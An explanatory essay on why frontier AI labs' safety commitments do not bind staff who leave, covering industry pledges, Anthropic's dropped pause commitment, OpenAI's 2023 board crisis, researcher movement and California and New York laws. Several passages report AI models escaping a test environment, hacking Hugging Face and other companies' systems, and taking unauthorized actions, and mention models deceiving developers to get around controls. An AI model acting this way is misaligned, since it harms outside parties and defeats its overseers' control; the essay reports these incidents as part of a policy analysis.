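# Safety commitments that bind AI labs but not the staff who leave them

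## What does it mean that a safety commitment binds a lab but not its staff?

Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. A safety commitment is a lab's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or pause those models. The exit problem is that this promise binds the company but not its staff, who can resign and do the same work at a rival or at a company they found.

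A hypothetical researcher spends two years at a lab and helps write its safety policy. Under the policy, the lab tests how much each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and delays release until safeguards are in place. The researcher designs some of those tests and also learns a lot about how the lab makes its models so capable. The researcher then resigns and joins a company that has no safety policy and runs no weapons tests, to train a model about as capable as the old lab's. Nobody has broken a promise, because the old lab still tests its own models, the new company never said it would test its models, and the researcher never personally promised anything about safety.

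The researcher still has some obligations to the old lab. The researcher signed a confidentiality agreement and must keep the lab's secrets. Trade secret law would forbid using those secrets at the new company even without that agreement. Depending on where the researcher lives, a contract may also forbid working for a competitor for some months, and an exit agreement may forbid criticizing the lab or attach conditions to the researcher's shares. None of these obligations requires the researcher to test the new model, to refuse to work on it while nobody tests it, or to warn anyone.

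### Who makes safety commitments

The most detailed commitments are the frameworks that companies write for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, the company adds stronger security and tighter controls on use. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for what California's SB 53 and other laws require, and still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

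Governments have also gathered joint pledges from companies. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House, including security testing by insiders and outsiders before release. The law firm Jones Day described the promises as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made the same promises that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

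The pledge that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Each company agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and publish a safety framework, according to the text that the document archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. When METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. So the researcher in the invented case could move to a company that had promised a framework but not published one.

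The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed alongside President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Under the accord a company should have four layers of control:

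- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to it, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The original text had no penalties or dates. On December 3, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White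 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

Six named people signed the accord as company officers. If Brockman left OpenAI tomorrow, the company would still have to meet its audit commitment, but he would have no obligations under the accord. The Seoul text likewise assigns duties to "organisations" throughout, including assessing risks, setting thresholds, and assigning roles and responsibilities. These pledges mention employees mostly as a security risk. Both the 2023 and the 2024 signatories promised to invest in safeguards against "insider threat", meaning staff who might steal or leak a model.

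Safety commitments also have problems separate from staff departures. A company can rewrite its own promise. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and lists eight versions up to May 2026; METR's *Published company policies* already lists a ninth. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Many promises are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Clearer wording and a ban on revisions would fix both problems, but the commitments would still not bind researchers who leave.

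### Why the promise ends with the job

A public commitment is usually not a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it. If a lab breaks one, a regulator might argue that the lab deceived customers or investors, but that claim would be against the lab rather than its staff.

While researchers work at a lab, its safety policy binds them indirectly, through their duty to follow their employer's lawful instructions. The lab can instruct them to run the weapons tests before release and discipline those who skip them. It can also set up ways to catch violations. Anthropic, for instance, gives its employees an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. All of this rests on the lab's authority over its employees, which ends when they leave.

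Contract terms can outlast the job if the parties write them that way, as in a confidentiality agreement. But the employment contract binds only the lab and the researcher. The next employer is not a party to that contract or to the lab's public promise. It can tell the researcher to train the model and skip the tests, and the researcher now has a duty to follow its instructions.

A lab could try to write a term that bars departing staff from helping to release a model without specified tests, wherever they work next. Ordinary leaving terms protect only the employer's secrets, customers, reputation and lead over competitors.

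### What leaves with a person and what stays

Three valuable things stay at the lab when staff leave. The first is computing power, the thousands of specialized chips needed to train a frontier model. The second is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, so anyone who copies them has the model. The 2023 signatories promised to treat weights as core intellectual property, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The third is the written record: code, documents and experiment logs.

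Labs work hard to keep model weights in-house. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans under which nobody would have standing high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, get a colleague's approval and receive temporary access, and most research tools would not access the weights directly. But in May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 Security Standard, one of its security levels, no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders.

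Staff who leave a lab take their skills and judgment with them, such as a sense of which of ten promising ideas deserves a month of expensive computing time. They also remember results. A researcher who watched a training method fail can warn the next employer against trying it without taking any documents. In 2024, Anthropic planned to restrict access to sensitive assets, including training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training starts). Such restrictions keep a technique from people who don't need it, but they don't stop people who used it every day from taking that knowledge elsewhere.

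The exit problem is probably most serious when staff move between established companies, because a rival with chips already running may lack only the know-how that a leaver brings. Someone who leaves to found a company must first raise the money for chips, which takes time, though new labs with rich investors can catch up.

Leaving can also help safety. The researcher in the invented case knows how to design weapons tests and might persuade the new company to run them, though its managers are free to refuse.

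### How leaving weakens a commitment

Staff departures do damage in three ways, most directly when people take their skills to a company with weaker rules. Suppose two companies have enough chips, but only one has promised to hold back any model that fails a safety test. As people who can build such a model move to the other company, the promise still binds the first company but covers less and less of the work. Whole teams can move at once through a hire-and-license deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The safety commitment stays with the start-up, which may have few people left to carry it out.

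The threat of staff leaving can also deter a lab from keeping a demanding promise, even before anyone has left. If a lab pauses training, for example, rivals will try to recruit its researchers. Ambitious researchers want to work on the best models, and some hold shares whose value depends on the lab staying ahead. Managers can foresee this, so they weigh the likely departures as well as the lost revenue when deciding whether to pause. The departures would also speed up rivals, so the pause would slow the field less than it slows the lab. Promises that barely affect staff, such as publishing a report, create little of this pressure. A commitment to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, is among the most exposed to it. But researchers who care about a commitment may also threaten to leave if the lab breaks it.

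A lab can also escape a safety commitment if the people who leave it stay silent. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a lab has kept its word, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes part of the difficulty to vague commitments. Insiders can tell, and former insiders no longer have a job there to lose if they become whistleblowers (current or former workers who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organization). If the lab's leaving terms keep them quiet, it can break a promise with little consequence, because few people will ever find out.

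A lab that places stricter terms on departing staff may slow the loss of skilled people to less careful companies, but it may also make its own breaches of the commitment harder to discover.

### What leaving terms forbid, and the duty they lack

Employers can restrict competition from departing staff with a non-compete or garden leave. A non-compete is a contract term barring a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for a set time. Courts treat it as a restraint of trade, a limit on a person's freedom to work, and enforce it only under certain conditions or, in some places, not at all. Garden leave is a period in which the employer pays a departing employee but bars them from working there or anywhere else. The person usually remains an employee until the period ends, so the ordinary duties of the job still apply.

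Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements also restrict disclosure. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids misappropriating it, which means acquiring, disclosing or using it by improper means or in breach of a duty. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to disclose an employer's non-public information. It can also cover information that trade secret law doesn't, such as an embarrassing test result that would be of no use to a competitor.

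A nondisparagement term is a promise not to criticize a former employer, even with true or public information. A former employee who repeats a newspaper's report that the lab skipped a test discloses no secret, but may still break this promise.

A lab can use equity to penalize people financially for breaking any of these duties. Vested equity is shares or similar units that an employee has already earned, and at a frontier lab it can be worth far more than a salary. The company can take back pay or equity it has already delivered, which is called a clawback, or cancel equity before delivery or sale, which is called forfeiture.

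A former employee may owe the old lab duties not to compete with it, disclose its confidential information or criticize it. All three are duties to refrain from doing something, and the lab can waive any of them when it likes. None depends on how careful the new employer is, so a non-compete blocks a move to a more cautious lab as well as to a reckless one. The duty not to disclose can even work against safety, because if the old lab's test for weapons capabilities is a trade secret, a researcher may not be free to use it on the new lab's model.

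A duty to build safely would apply at an employee's new job, whoever the employer was, and would sometimes require the employee to act. It would also have to be within one person's power. A single researcher seldom decides whether a company releases a model, so a company's promise to release nothing untested would make hardly any sense coming from an employee. An employee could promise to refuse certain work, to run a test when it falls within the job, or to report that nobody ran it. Someone would then need both the right and the motive to enforce that promise. The former lab has little reason to pay lawyers over the safety of a rival's model, and the public, which bears the risk, is not a party to the promise.

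## Can staff make a lab drop a promise by threatening to leave?

Staff have forced a frontier lab to reverse a major decision at least once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly the whole company threatened to resign unless he came back. He returned within five days. The decision was not a safety commitment, but the episode shows how much power a lab's staff have when they can all leave for the same employer.

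### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the non-profit's board could hire and fire the chief executive. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The board had six members, and four votes were enough to remove anyone. The members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

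On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman over a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

On Saturday investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. In a memo to staff, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the firing a breakdown in communication and said it had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Altman came to the office on Sunday for talks, which failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman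 would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board a letter saying they might quit and join the new group at Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

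The board kept its full legal power until it gave way, and no court or shareholder had overruled it. That power let it decide who ran OpenAI, but it couldn't stop the people who made OpenAI valuable from leaving to work for Altman elsewhere. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the work had stopped too, but most of the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, which no non-profit board controlled. The directors would have lost the company without slowing the technology.

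Microsoft's offer was also far better than what most departing researchers can expect, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to its technology. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some employees later told Business Insider that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that few people wanted to work at Microsoft. The board gave in before anyone found out how many employees would have left.

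The crisis is much weaker evidence about how staff would react to a safety decision. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that an outside law firm had reached a similar conclusion and had also ruled out the pace of development as a cause. Toner later complicated this account by saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but staff had heard no such claim when they signed. They were choosing between a popular chief executive and a board that would not explain itself. A board that published an alarming test result and paused one model might keep many more of its staff.

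### Why a pause could drive staff out

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies the same worry to safety pauses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) Its author claims no real knowledge of how labs run internally and assumes they have basically no plans for a pause.

Suppose a lab with no plan for pausing stops training overnight because a model has crossed a danger threshold. The people who train its largest models are hit hardest, because they lose their projects and perhaps their jobs. They also tend to have high status and long track records, so they can rally their colleagues. A lab that expects to lose these people has a strong reason never to pause, and if it pauses anyway, it will keep losing staff to labs that don't.

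The departures can also defeat the purpose of the pause. Researchers who leave help other companies reach the level their old lab judged dangerous, and one of those companies may not notice when it gets there. It would be safer for the researchers to stay at the paused lab, even with little to do, and they could personally pledge to stay.

All of this is a prediction, and the post offers no data on what staff would do. It is easier to judge with numbers.

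### One employee's choice, with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. A lab has 100 key researchers. Each holds unvested shares, meaning shares they will receive only if they stay, which are worth $4 million before the pause and vest over the next two years. Rival labs offer the same salaries, so only the shares matter. Shares that have already vested don't affect the choice either, since a leaver normally keeps them and they lose value whether or not their owner stays. (OpenAI's exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk.)

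One researcher has $4 million in unvested shares that vest over two years. A rival offers $3 million in shares over the same period. The lab then announces a long pause, and its shares fall by 20%. The researcher's unvested shares are now worth $3.2 million, still $200,000 more than the offer, so the researcher stays.

Now suppose that each departure lowers the share price by another 1% of its original level, because investors doubt that the lab can catch up without its best people. If *n* researchers have left, staying is worth

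$$V(n) = 4 \times (0.80 - 0.01n) = 3.2 - 0.04n$$

in millions of dollars. Each departure therefore costs everyone who remains $40,000. After five departures our researcher is indifferent between staying and leaving, and after the sixth, leaving pays better. Researchers with different offers go at different points:

| Researchers | Rival's offer | Value of staying when they decide | Choice | Total departures |
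|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.3 million | $3.2 million | leave | 10 |
| 15 | $3.0 million | $2.8 million | leave | 25 |
| 25 | $2.5 million | $2.2 million | leave | 50 |
| 50 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | stay | 50 |

The pause alone would have led ten people to leave, but the lab loses fifty. The size of the loss depends heavily on how much each departure lowers the share price. If each one lowered the price by 0.2% instead of 1%, staying would still be worth $3.12 million after the first ten left, and nobody else would leave.

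Expected departures matter as much as actual ones. A researcher who expects colleagues to leave will want to go before the shares fall further. When hundreds of employees sign an open letter threatening to leave, as they did at OpenAI, all staff learn at the same time how many of their colleagues might go.

The example covers only money. Some researchers would stay because they think the pause is right, and others would leave over a much smaller loss because they want to work on the best models.

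### Could a lab keep its staff through a pause?

The LessWrong post suggests that a lab give early notice of a pause, for instance by running an internal prediction market, where employees bet on whether a pause will happen, and by warning everyone when one looks likely within a year. The lab could also keep an up-to-date plan for reorganizing the company, so that fewer people have nothing to do. One commenter would give each employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if training stops. Unhappy employees could take paid time off, for several years if necessary. The post also recommends a culture that honors small personal sacrifices, and agreements between companies to pause together.

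Another commenter thought the most important remedy, which had been left out, was to pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the lab stopped making its models more capable. Someone replied that labs could also buy back shares that employees already hold.

In the invented example, a bonus of $150,000 for staying would keep the first ten researchers, and then nobody else would have a reason to leave. The lab doesn't know who those ten are, so it would have to pay all 100 researchers, at a total cost of $15 million. The bonus would fail if the ten expected just two colleagues to leave anyway, because staying would then be worth $3.27 million to them, less than the $3.3 million on offer. Replacing everyone's unvested shares with $3.4 million in cash would work however many colleagues they expected to leave, but it would cost $340 million while the lab has stopped building new products.

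A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* doubted that any such spending could work. They argued that a lab that pauses gives up its lead, and that using its savings to pay people not to advance the technology would only delay defeat. Skilled researchers are scarce because few people have ever had access to large computing clusters, and tens of thousands more will learn the work if there is demand for them. Rivals could also use AI to do the research and need fewer people. This last point has become more plausible because, by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If AI replaces researchers, staff lose some of their power to punish a lab for pausing, but the paused lab's rivals also need its people less.

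Other commenters argued about whether a lab could move everyone to safety work. One knew of few large companies that had changed direction within weeks, and pointed out that the right safety projects would depend on what had caused the pause. Another replied that software companies reorganize all the time, that people who keep servers running hardly care what the servers do, and that good researchers probably already have safety ideas. A third thought only a lab that already devoted much of its effort to safety could manage the switch. One commenter expected governments to take over the labs before any of this mattered, and to forbid researchers from working for anyone else.

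### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its policy. It committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

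The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to plan ahead for a pause. The company would "manage our plans and finances" so it could afford to stop training, and would use the pause to work on security and other safeguards while its partners kept access to existing models. A commenter cited this promise to dispute the LessWrong post's assumption that labs had no plans. But the promise covered only money and customers, and did not mention what would happen to employees' work or shares.

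The promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would still restrict both release and further scaling if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough.

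Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned many of its stricter future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason was competition between companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic added that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could easily meet the highest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, the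 company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the required defenses by then without pausing, potentially for years, and some companies not far behind would treat such a pause as an opportunity. The promise had also begun to distort the tests that were supposed to trigger it. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, since the opposite finding could badly damage the company.

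Neither the announcement nor the policy gives staff departures as a reason, and Karnofsky's argument about rivals doesn't depend on them. Departures could still have played a part, since a lab that falls behind will probably lose people and can't do safety research without researchers, but this is a guess. The public record supports the simpler explanation that Anthropic dropped the promise because it feared other companies, and contains no evidence that staff forced the change.

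Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and a frank risk report won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather the company be honest about that than make a promise it wouldn't keep. That seems right, but it means accepting that the industry's strongest safety commitment was never very strong.

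Some of the commitment survives in version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
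- Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In the first situation, if researchers left during the delay and helped a competitor catch up, the company would lose its lead and the policy would no longer require it to wait.

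### The pauses of 2026

Labs paused some of their work in 2026, but for much shorter periods than those discussed in the LessWrong post. After its AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in July, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This reassignment is close to the "pause role" the commenter proposed.

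On November 30 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. Its shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A pause evidently doesn't have to make the shares fall, as it does in the invented example. But investors were reacting to a delay of weeks, and on the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

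Some staff push for caution rather than speed. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it was driving the industry toward AI that builds its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices once they heard why candidates had turned them down. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a lab that breaks its promises also risks losing people.

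More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They acknowledge that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc slowdowns, in comments to Fortune (2026). A pause that covered every frontier lab would also weaken the staff's threat to leave, because no rival could offer them the work their own lab had stopped.

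## Where do departing staff go, and which safety rules apply there?

About 60% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. All three have published safety policies, and California law now requires companies of their size to follow a published safety framework. People who leave to start their own labs face lighter rules. That requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a new lab can train a very large model before it has any revenue.

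### How often researchers change labs

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for every departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

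These ratios also rise when a company hires faster, so they don't measure how likely a researcher is to leave. Suppose two labs each employ 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year, but one hires 200 people and the other hires 2,000. Their ratios are 2 and 20, though staff leave both at the same rate. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, against 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind, so growth probably explains much of Anthropic's lead. The DeepMind figure covers one quarter of 2026, while the others cover 2025.

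Zeki may miss people who don't make their job changes public. It also leaves out managers and executives, who have the most say in whether a lab keeps its promises. Some DeepMind staff have non-competes, so their moves can show up months after they decide to leave.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan doesn't break down the other 40%. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires in these roles fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. Mistral is one of six companies that had signed the Seoul pledge but not published a framework when METR compiled its list.

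### Moving to another large lab

In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Within a day, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies, but each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so their commitments may be weaker than Google's.

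A published policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

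The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It named OpenAI's foundation and its business as defendants, but no employees.

### Starting or joining a new lab

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. No lab then had a detailed policy on when to hold back a dangerous model, so the founders were not giving up such a commitment by leaving. Anthropic published one in September 2023, after it had started selling Claude, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. In this case, people who left a lab strengthened the industry's commitments, though they also added a competitor to the industry.

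Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that year. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had released no model by January 2026. Sutskever had said that it might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. This is a founder's remark about products and sets no tests for models that the company trains and uses internally, though it sounds stricter than most labs' policies.

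Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By January 2026, its only product was a tool for adapting open-source models. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already left for Meta. Two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that she was also returning to OpenAI, to work on AI that helps improve its successors.

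Both labs opened after the Seoul pledge of May 2024, and neither was among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published safety policies. Several researchers moved from OpenAI, which has a policy, to a lab without one, and then back. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the departures from Thinking Machines. New labs may struggle to get enough chips, which would limit how far a lab without safety rules can get.

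But famous researchers can still raise large sums. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

### When a larger company hires the team

Technology companies spend billions of dollars on deals to hire a start-up's staff and license its technology. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* calls these deals "reverse-acquihires". In March 2024, Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI, which had signed the White House pledge in July 2023. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to businesses. It signed the Seoul pledge in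 May 2024 but, like Mistral, had published no safety framework when METR compiled its list.

Inflection's promises still applied only to Inflection, which had lost most of the people who could build a frontier model. Those people now worked for Microsoft, which had signed both pledges and later published a framework.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license technology from a smaller company, Contextual AI, and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive (Bloomberg Law, *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal*, 2026). Google was on METR's list and Contextual was not, so the researchers probably came under stricter rules.

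In both deals, staff went to a company large enough to pay for them, and large companies are more likely to have safety policies. Such a deal would do the most damage if the start-up's policy were stricter than the larger company's.

### How SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework

A safety law can cover a departing researcher's future work in a way that the old lab's promise can't, because it applies to the new employer too. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law of this kind. Its text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds:

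- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of its affiliates counts, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

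A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. If the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

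The company still chooses what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to check them. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also make its most demanding promises outside the framework. For example, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so the duty to comply probably doesn't cover them.

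California's legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments made in response to opposition raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The law also did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Companies must report "critical safety incidents", but most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,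 2026).

### The rules in New York and Europe

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a lab can't avoid it just by having its offices elsewhere. The state can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

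The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds. The earlier version defined a large developer by its computing rather than its revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A start-up with no revenue could have faced the full duties if it spent enough on training.

Illinois has also enacted a law with the same thresholds as California's. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the state laws into federal law and bar states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Such a law would keep the revenue threshold and prevent states from lowering it.

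The European Union has no revenue threshold. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Otherwise they must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The rules apply to models that a company offers in the EU, wherever it trains them.

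### A new lab with $2 billion and no revenue

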